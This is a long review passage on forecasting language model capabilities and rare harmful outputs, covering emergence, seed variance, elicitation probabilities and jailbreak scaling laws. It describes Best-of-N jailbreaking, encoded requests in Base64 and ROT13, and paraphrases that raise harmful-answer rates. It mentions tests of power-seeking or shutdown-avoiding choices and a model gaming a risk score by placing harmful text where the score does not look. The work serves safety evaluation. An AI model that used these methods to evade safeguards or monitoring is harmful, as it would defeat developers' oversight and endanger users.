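Some tasks necessarily have a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage. The result refutes the claim that no ability ever appears suddenly, but we can't tell from one purpose-built problem how many of the published jumps come from such thresholds.

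*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported jumps in ability.

### The same training run with a different random seed

Developers start training from random parameters and feed in the data in a random order, using a number called the seed to fix both. Most scaling studies include only one model of each size, so their results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

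In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on counting and addition, with 200 to 250 seeds at each size. For addition, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few in between. A researcher who followed a single seed across sizes could see a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the seed.

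As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score among those runs both rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. In an invented example, a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores zero, and the chance of success at four model sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. The average score over many seeds is then 9%, 36%, 63% and 86%. A developer who trains one model at each size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the third size.

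Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they rescored the addition runs with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so exact match did not create the split. Models with a single layer never handled the longer numbers. The successful group appeared suddenly once models had enough layers, though at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so researchers used two small Qwen2.5 models for their test on MMLU. They scrambled the last part of each network and retrained it with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. This split also appeared in the loss and was very unlikely to be due to chance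 (p < 0.001). All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better.

Guessing also gives 25% on MMLU, so the groups differed mostly in whether they had learned to answer with a letter, rather than in how well they knew the subject. Answering with a letter is a real skill, and learning it might help explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found on similar exams. Still, a half-retrained small model is weak evidence about how much a frontier model varies from seed to seed, which nobody has measured on this scale.

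If luck matters as much in full-sized models, even a perfect forecast of an emergent skill would be a probability, because the developer will train the large model only once. Developers could also look for early signs of the skill by training a small model several times with different seeds. Suppose a small model has a 30% chance of learning to use a certain kind of code. One run will probably show nothing, but ten runs would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Averaging the ten scores would lose some of this information, since an average of 27% could mean that every run is mediocre or that three are excellent.

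Averages over many different models can mislead in a similar way. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed thousands of open models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But if model families jump in ability at different sizes, their average will rise gradually.

### When the outcome itself is a threshold

A smooth metric is useful only if it measures something people care about. Snell and colleagues point out that in many practical and policy settings, the outcome of interest may be discontinuous. For example, a program that is 98% correct may not run. Knowing that the share of correct tokens is rising steadily doesn't help a developer much in predicting whether an attack will produce working malware, because that depends on the whole program.

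*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the search for smooth metrics may involve hindsight bias. Researchers notice a jump on the natural metric, then look for another metric that would have revealed it in advance. Finding one afterwards doesn't show that they would have picked it beforehand, or that they could have used it to forecast the outcome they cared about.

The objection is a strong reason not to call the jumps a "mirage", since an ability that becomes useful suddenly has sudden consequences. It's a weaker reason to reject the metric argument as a method of forecasting. If a researcher knows that success requires 200 correct characters, they can use a steady trend in accuracy per character to predict when success will become common. This is easier for decoding because the smooth metric is obvious from the start and its relationship to success is fairly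 well understood. It's much harder for writing working malware, because nobody has a comparable formula for predicting success from partial progress.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts of this kind can work. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used models' results on ordinary benchmarks to predict performance on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. The predictions were accurate even when the fit used only models that did badly on the four tasks. The paper notes that the original charts had very few points, so some jumps may have looked unpredictable mainly because nobody had tested the models in between. However, the researchers already knew the outcomes on these tasks, so hindsight could have influenced the predictions, as in the previous objection.

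*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that jumps will become gradual under a continuous score, and proposes a stricter test. The steps are to score a benchmark both ways, fit a curve to the continuous score below the threshold, predict the scale at which the jump should come, and compare that with the jump observed. A jump in the continuous score itself would be evidence of a real discontinuity. A forecaster could run the same test on a code that current models can't quite use, and publish the prediction before the next model comes out.

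### The probability of the wrong answers

Even a smooth metric can be hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks and traced the difficulty of predicting performance on multiple-choice questions to the probabilities that models assign to the wrong options.

Those probabilities enter the calculation when the scoring keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

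$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{right}) + \sum p(\text{wrong options})}$$

This step makes the result much harder to predict from compute, even though the formula is smooth. Converting the result to a Brier score makes little difference.

Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the right answer on a question with four options. It answers correctly if each wrong option has 20%, but incorrectly if one of them has 50%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability between two wrong options can change whether the model gets one question right and leave the result on another unchanged, so the effects don't cancel out.

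This qualifies the argument of the 2023 paper, which Schaeffer also led. The earlier paper recommended continuous metrics such as the Brier score because they turn jumps into smooth curves. The later one finds that the Brier score is hardly any easier to predict from compute than the probability it is calculated from. The later paper also makes the results of Du and colleagues less surprising. When four options share nearly all the probability, the probability of the right one can rise only if the total for the others falls, so it can stay flat while the model gets better at predicting text in general.

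Wei and colleagues had observed a version of this in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, and performance rose sharply only at the scale where the two diverged.

Whether a model helps or refuses is probably hard to predict for the same reason, but this is an inference, since none of these studies measured refusals. If the request is encoded, the model may also misunderstand it and do neither. The probabilities below are invented.

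| Model | Helps | Refuses | Does neither | Helps, as a share of clear responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 2% | 97% | 33% |
| Large, version A | 65% | 33% | 2% | 66% |
| Large, version B | 5% | 93% | 2% | 5% |

As the model learns the code, it becomes more likely both to help and to refuse, because each is a sensible response to a request it has understood. A forecaster could predict from decoding tests that the last 97% would shrink to 2% and still not know whether to expect version A or version B. Among real models, GPT-4 could read Base64 and complied with about a third of the requests written in it, while GPT-5 could read most requests in ROT13 and complied with none.

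The parallel isn't exact, because the models in the 2024 study had been trained only to predict text, while developers also train chat models to refuse. That training could make the choice between helping and refusing more predictable than a choice between exam answers, at least for requests that resemble the training examples. Chat models also usually sample their responses instead of always giving the most likely one. Version B would therefore help about one time in twenty, and a test that recorded only its most likely response would miss this.

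Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every answer option on every question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate well. The equivalent for refusals would be to track, for each request, how likely each model in a series is to begin helping or begin declining. If the two probabilities are getting closer, a small further change could reverse the usual response, even if every model tested so far has refused.

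## Can a failure be forecast while it is still rare?

If a tester sends a model 300 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers, the true rate could still be about 1%. It takes about $3/p$ samples to be 95% sure of seeing an answer that has probability $p$. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to memorised text. A passage the model writes once in a million samples takes about three million samples to see with 95% confidence.

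A model that refuses a request once may comply if asked again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak. They first took each model's most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests where the most likely answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
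|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these harmful answers may be grading errors. An automated grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. Olmo's rate was only 17.9%, which suggests that this grader was more accurate, at least on Olmo's answers. Grading errors therefore probably don't explain most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models.

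### Measuring a small chance

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get refusals in an ordinary test even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. Like other continuous metrics, elicitation probability can distinguish between cases that get the same yes-or-no result.

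The simplest way to measure how often a failure occurs is to sample many answers and count, but the rarer the failure, the more samples this takes. If the tester cares about one particular sentence, they can calculate its probability without sampling by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. For example, a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of about one in a million. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out all other wordings of the same harmful answer.

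Angell and colleagues used a third method, importance sampling, which requires access to the model's parameters. They altered the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers much more often. They then sampled $k$ answers from the copy and corrected for the difference between the two:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

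Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write each of them. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 50 are harmful and each counts as a thousandth, so the estimate is 0.0001. A tester who took 500 samples from the original would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. On real models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting to produce similar estimates.

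### Extending the line to more queries

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast the worst query in a much larger deployment. The method has five steps:

1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries that the released model will receive, and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
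3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, about two in 1,000 score as high as the second, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares, plotted against $\psi$.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in 100,000 reaches is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

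The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the line in step 4 is straight. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches, and $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants that depend on the fitted line, then

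$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-\gamma}$$

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks $-\log Q$ by the same fraction. In this invented example, a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the other two. (A real fit would use ten points.)

| Queries | Elicitation probability reached | $-\ln p$ | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
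| Top 0.1% (measured) | 0.0001 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 0.002 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 0.017 | 4.1 | −1.41 |

From the first row to the second, $-\ln p$ falls by a third, and the forecast assumes that it keeps falling by a third. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the forecast is that about one query in 100,000 will get a harmful answer once in every 60 tries.

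A straight line through the logarithm of $p$ would have forecast 1%, then 100%, then an impossible 10,000%. The score $\psi$ avoids this because each of its values corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

Besides the worst query, a developer might want to forecast the chance that at least one query in a large set gets a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and forecast it from the same line. It can be high even when the risk from each query is low. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer will produce about ten harmful answers.

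### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries per substance. The researchers fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of them and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both before and after post-training. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not only the highest ten.

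The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. One reason is that a line fitted to ten scores from a small test is noisy. Larger tests helped. With 900 queries used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%.

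Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is usually tiny. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. They correctly forecast whether the worst query would elicit the term more than half the time in 75% of cases.

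The method also beat the baseline in a test of ordinary use. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice, with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The errors were larger, at 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline, in cases where the test had turned up no misaligned choice, which are the ones where a developer needs a forecast.

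All of this assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. That will often be false for attackers, who read about new jailbreaks and change their methods. Even innocent rewording can matter a great deal. When Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase harmful requests, one request's elicitation probability on Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test set written in plain English is even less useful for forecasting responses to requests in a code that nobody has tried yet.

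Angell and colleagues used 30% of these paraphrases to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and consisted of other wordings of largely the same 309 requests.

### Eleven models with forecasts that were too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026), Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven unmodified models from two families and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples.

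For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. The table shows each model's largest shortfall across deployment sizes, measured as the true worst probability divided by the forecast from 44 prompts.

| Qwen3 model | Times too low | Gemma 3 model | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
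| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
| 32B | 19 | | |

The errors show no general trend with model size. In Gemma 3 they rise steadily from 1 billion parameters upwards, but the smallest Gemma breaks the pattern and the Qwen3 models don't follow it. The figures exaggerate the typical error, since each comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast was worst. The test was also small, with 44 prompts, less than half as many as in the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. Still, all eleven models' errors are in the same direction, which is hard to dismiss as noise, especially because Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that noise alone tends to make these forecasts too high.

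They identify two ways the line can come out too low. The scores may curve upwards beyond the range of the test, or the deployment may include a rare kind of query that the test missed. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a test of 44 prompts has a 96% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 10,000 contains about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and no method of drawing it can fix this, because those prompts may carry no information about the dangerous ones. A new encoding attack would be an example of such a rare query.

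Forecasts can also be too high when scores level off near a ceiling that the test did not reach. With Qwen3-0.6B and a similar score for offensive replies, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, while those from 5,000 or 25,000 were too high. A developer therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by fine-tuning it until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempt on the WildChat prompts also improved the forecasts, but the models' replies to ordinary questions then consisted mostly of asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left nearly all ordinary replies normal. As they acknowledge, training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure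 of risk, because a model might learn to put the harmful part of its reply after the part that the score measures.

### Many tries at the same request

An attacker who fails can also try the same request again. According to Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the attack success rate approximately follows a power law in the number of tries, over several orders of magnitude. In symbols, if $S_k$ is the share of requests for which at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, then

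$$-\log S_k \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

This is puzzling, because for a single request the chance that every try fails is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Requests differ in difficulty, and the hardest ones make the average chance of failure shrink more slowly. The table shows the share of requests for which every try has failed, for three invented groups of equal size.

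| Tries | 10% chance per try | 1% chance per try | 0.1% chance per try | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Each group's share falls quickly once the number of tries is large enough, but a harder group remains, so the overall share falls slowly. After 1,000 tries only the hardest group is left, and the overall share falls quickly too. If there were always a harder group, in the right proportions, the slow decline would continue as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this happens when the number of requests with a per-try chance near $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ for small $p$. They also explain an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues, where success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law because every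 request eventually worked and no hard ones remained to slow the rise.

A tester can therefore measure how the chance of failure per try varies between requests and calculate how likely a failure becomes over many more tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this by fitting a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), which implies a power law.

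Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, ask when the decline is polynomial, like a power law, and when it is exponential. For a large number of tries, they derive

$$1 - S_k \approx C\,k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k}$$

where $e^{-\mu}$ is the chance of a safe answer to the safest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the decline is polynomial. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of a harmful answer, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential term eventually takes over. In their experiments, an attack that added text to the prompt could push a model from the first case to the second. Under attack, the decline stayed roughly polynomial for a stronger GPT model but was much faster for Llama 3.2 3B. Anyone who had extrapolated from the small model would have got the form of the curve wrong for the large one, as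 well as its constants. But this compares only two models, from different companies, so safety training could explain the difference as easily as capability.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the reason for the exponential decline. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two tries to above 2 after a few hundred. Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the limited number of requests in the test, since any finite list has a hardest request, and the curve must become exponential once only that one is left. The last row of the table above shows the same effect. When Biroli drew smaller random subsets of the requests, the exponential decline started earlier, as it should if this explanation is correct.

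The disagreement affects forecasts. For two Qwen2.5 models, Biroli fitted a statistical model with a drifting exponent to at most 100 variations of each request and extrapolated to 10,000. Its forecasts of the share of requests that would resist were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. This is good evidence for the drifting exponent on those two models, although most of the experiments added noise inside the language model, which an ordinary user can't do.

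Biroli's results also show how much the measured failure rate depends on the grader. One automated grader flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, and another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. When a person checked samples of the flagged answers, only 14% of the first grader's were harmful, compared with 79% of the second's. The extrapolation worked with either grader, but a forecast that accurately predicts a grader's flags can still be far off about how many answers are harmful.

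### From one model to the next

These methods forecast how a model that the tester already has will behave given more queries or more tries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, describes a more direct approach. They replay past conversations with a model that is about to be released, and use its rate of misbehaviour as a forecast of the rate after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecast got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. But this approach also requires a finished model, so it comes too late for a developer who wants to know what a larger model will do before training it.

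A developer could instead measure a rare failure on several sizes of model and extend the trend to the next size. The closest thing to a test of this comes from research on capabilities. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers from small models until one or two were correct, up to about 100,000 samples per question. This revealed success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They then used essentially the same formula as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo for the chance of getting a whole answer right, with $N$ as the number of parameters:

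$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

$-\log P$ shrinks by a fixed fraction for each tenfold increase in parameters, just as it does for each tenfold increase in queries. If a model with 10 million parameters succeeded once in a million tries and one with 100 million succeeded once in 10,000, the forecast success rate would be 0.2% at a billion parameters and 1.7% at 10 billion.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Before training the largest, they forecast its score on a programming test to within 0.05%. On some other tasks, success rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low.

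Nobody seems to have tried this on a safety failure, and it would probably work less well there. The formula assumes that a model gets steadily better at producing the answer as its loss falls, which may hold for reading a code but not for complying with a harmful request. If a small model complies once in 100,000 tries, that rate doesn't show whether the ability or the willingness to comply is rare. Forecasting the worst query would also require extrapolating over both queries and model sizes, which would add the errors of one extrapolation to those of the other.

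Existing results can't settle the question. In the study by Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers to more requests than Llama 3.1 8B, but two models from different releases aren't enough to establish a trend. Biroli tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 but adjusted the strength of the attack separately for each, so the attack success rates aren't comparable.

Schwarzer and Niekum come closest to having the necessary data, since they scored six sizes of Qwen3 and five of Gemma 3 on the same collection of prompts. They used the scores only to forecast each model's own worst case. Researchers could start by fitting a trend for each prompt across the smaller models in a family, then comparing the scores it predicts for the largest model with the scores already measured.

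## Can small models reveal a skill they do not yet have?

Flat scores don't show how close a model is to acquiring a skill, so researchers have looked for other signs by training weak models on the task, sampling them many thousands of times, comparing them with other developers' models and examining their internal workings. Almost all tests of these methods used ordinary benchmarks.

### Training a weak model on the task

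Snell and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which every available model scores no better than guessing. They found that fine-tuning on examples of the task allows weaker models to beat guessing, and that the more examples a model trains on, the weaker it can be.

Their formula for performance, introduced earlier, is

$$\text{Perf} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

where $L$ is pretraining loss, $E$ the onset, $A$ the slope after it and $B$ the score from guessing. Fine-tuning raises $E$, so models with a higher loss can do the task. How far $E$ moves depends on the number of training examples $D$:

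$$E(D) = k \cdot \log(D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The constants $k$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly the onset shifts as examples are added, and $C$ is the onset with a single example, where $\log D$ is zero.

Nobody can observe $E$ directly, so the forecaster fine-tunes many weak models on different amounts of data, substitutes the second formula into the first, and fits all five constants to the resulting scores at once. The forecaster then reduces $D$ to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary "few-shot" prompt. At that value, $E(D)$ is the forecast onset for models without fine-tuning. In this invented case, $k$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 1 and $C$ is 1.6, with natural logarithms.

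| Examples | Loss at which the skill appears |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.52 |
| 1,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.29 |
| 100 (fine-tuning) | 2.06 |
| 5 (in the prompt) | 1.76 (forecast) |

If the best available model has a loss of 2.0, it can do the task after training on 100 examples but not from five examples in a prompt. The forecast is that models will be able to do it from five examples once their loss drops below 1.76.

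Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at intervals during training. An early copy can stand in for a smaller model because, as Du and colleagues also found, models with the same loss perform about equally well. The researchers fitted the formula to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the larger two to find the true onset. They did this for MMLU, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true onset. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.)

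A margin of 0.1 nats is less tight than it sounds. In a later experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that reaching a loss 0.15 nats below that of Llama 2 70B would take a model with about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to a two- to threefold difference in model size. The difference would be smaller for models as small as OpenLLaMA, and many of the errors were well under 0.1 nats.

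To test how early the method works, the researchers repeated the forecasts without the later copies. The method succeeded using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the skill on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on grammar and 1.9 times less on common sense. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, so luck probably played some part. A developer planning to use ten times as much compute for the next model would want to know about skills that appear anywhere in that range. On grammar and common sense, the method has worked for less than half of that range, even on a logarithmic scale.

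In the Llama 2 experiment, the three models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. After fine-tuning them, Snell and colleagues forecast that the skill would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large.

The researchers do not know why fine-tuning moves the onset of a skill. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. They also warn that the method might fail for models trained differently, for example by distillation, and for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to agents.

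### Measuring very low success rates

Another approach, PassUntil, needs no extra training. Hu and colleagues sample answers from a model until one or two pass. If $r$ answers pass in $K$ tries, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They can fit the trend of success rate against model size to the average over a whole test or to each question separately. The table compares both forecasts with the actual score of their largest model, at 2.4 billion parameters.

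| Test | Actual score | Forecast from one trend | Forecast from a trend per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series of models | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Programming, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% comes from the first row and is the lowest of the four. The other question-by-question forecasts have errors of 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%, which are still good for scores that a normal test could barely distinguish from zero.

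The extrapolation was short, though. The largest model in the fit had 1.5 billion parameters, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.6 times as much compute to train, since Hu and colleagues trained every model on text in proportion to its size. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide any small improvement.

The formula did worst on tasks that resemble learning a new code. Hu and colleagues tried eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks, in which a model must use four examples in the prompt to learn a rule that deliberately goes against the patterns in ordinary text. On five of the tasks, success rose faster with size than the formula allows, so forecasts from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries, which left too few data points to judge. Each task had only 20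 questions, but the results are relevant to bijection learning because it depends on the same kind of ability.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the acceleration arises because a network can contain more than one circuit (a group of components that together carry out some method) for the same task. In this invented example, the first circuit is better in small models, but the second improves faster. Hu and colleagues also prove that tasks with several steps would have the opposite effect if each step followed the formula, because the hardest step would increasingly hold the model back.

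| Parameters | Success with the first circuit | Success with the second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0006% | about 0 |
| 100 million | 0.007% | 0.00001% |
| 1 billion | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 8% |

A forecaster who sampled the two smaller models would measure only the first circuit and forecast a success rate of 0.2% at 10 billion parameters, when the true rate would be about 8%. Hu and colleagues showed that curves of this kind fit their data better, but did not look for the circuits.

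### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made a forecast over a much longer distance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company registered predictions of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training had finished. The predictions came from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. If $C$ is training compute and $a$ and $k$ are constants, the trend was

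$$-\,\text{mean of}\,\log(\text{pass rate}) = a\,C^{-k}$$

which has the same form as Hu and colleagues' formula. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and made a prediction for each group. The report shows a close match for the third-easiest group and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

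OpenAI forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute, far more than Snell and colleagues' factor of four, as they acknowledge. But the two forecasts concern different questions. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough samples, so the small models already had the skill, at a low rate. Any problem that needed a skill they entirely lacked would have been among the 15 that OpenAI left out.

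The mean log pass rate, which OpenAI predicted, also does not determine how many problems a model solves. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, while a second model solves both 30% of the time. Both models have the same mean log pass rate, but the first solves 50% of the problems on average and the second solves 30%.

OpenAI did not publish enough about the method for others to repeat it. It named Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. GPT-4 reversed the decline seen in smaller models on this betting task. OpenAI also said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before starting future large training runs, and hoped this would become common.

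### Pooling many developers' models

A single series usually contains three to five models, too few to trace a sharp rise. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead pooled 77 models from 21 series. All were base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained.

Some developers get more ability out of the same compute, so the researchers compared models by their scores on standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second that emphasised reasoning and a third that emphasised programming brought the total to about 97%.

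Call these three measures $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. If $Y$ is a model's score on some new task, the method assumes that

$$\operatorname{logit}(Y) \approx \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha \qquad\qquad S_i \approx \theta_i \log C + \nu_i$$

The first equation has the same constants for every model, which allows the pooling. In the second, $\theta_i$ and $\nu_i$ differ between series because they describe how efficiently each developer turns compute $C$ into ability.

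Ruan and colleagues fitted the first equation to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and used it to predict the other 30, including Llama 2 70B, which took ten times as much compute as the 7B model. On all four supposedly emergent tasks, the predictions were much better than predictions from compute alone. One of these tasks was unscrambling words, which is closer to decoding than most benchmarks. For two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to lower the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value, because many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. The method also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models that scored more than 10% lower.

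To guard against hindsight, Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is better evidence than most forecasting methods have, but a very strong model is an easy test if it is already past the steep part of the curve, where almost any S-shaped curve would be accurate.

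The method works with few models, since 12 well-chosen ones gave nearly the same results as all 47, but some of them must do slightly better than guessing. To use the first equation on a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer must predict its benchmark scores. The second equation predicts them from compute, but only if the new model belongs to the same series and the developer hasn't changed the training recipe much.

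### Easier tests and better measures

Researchers could also find a simpler task that weak models can already do and on which scores rise earlier than on the harder task. Berti and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues used such proxy tasks in 2024 to anticipate emergent abilities.

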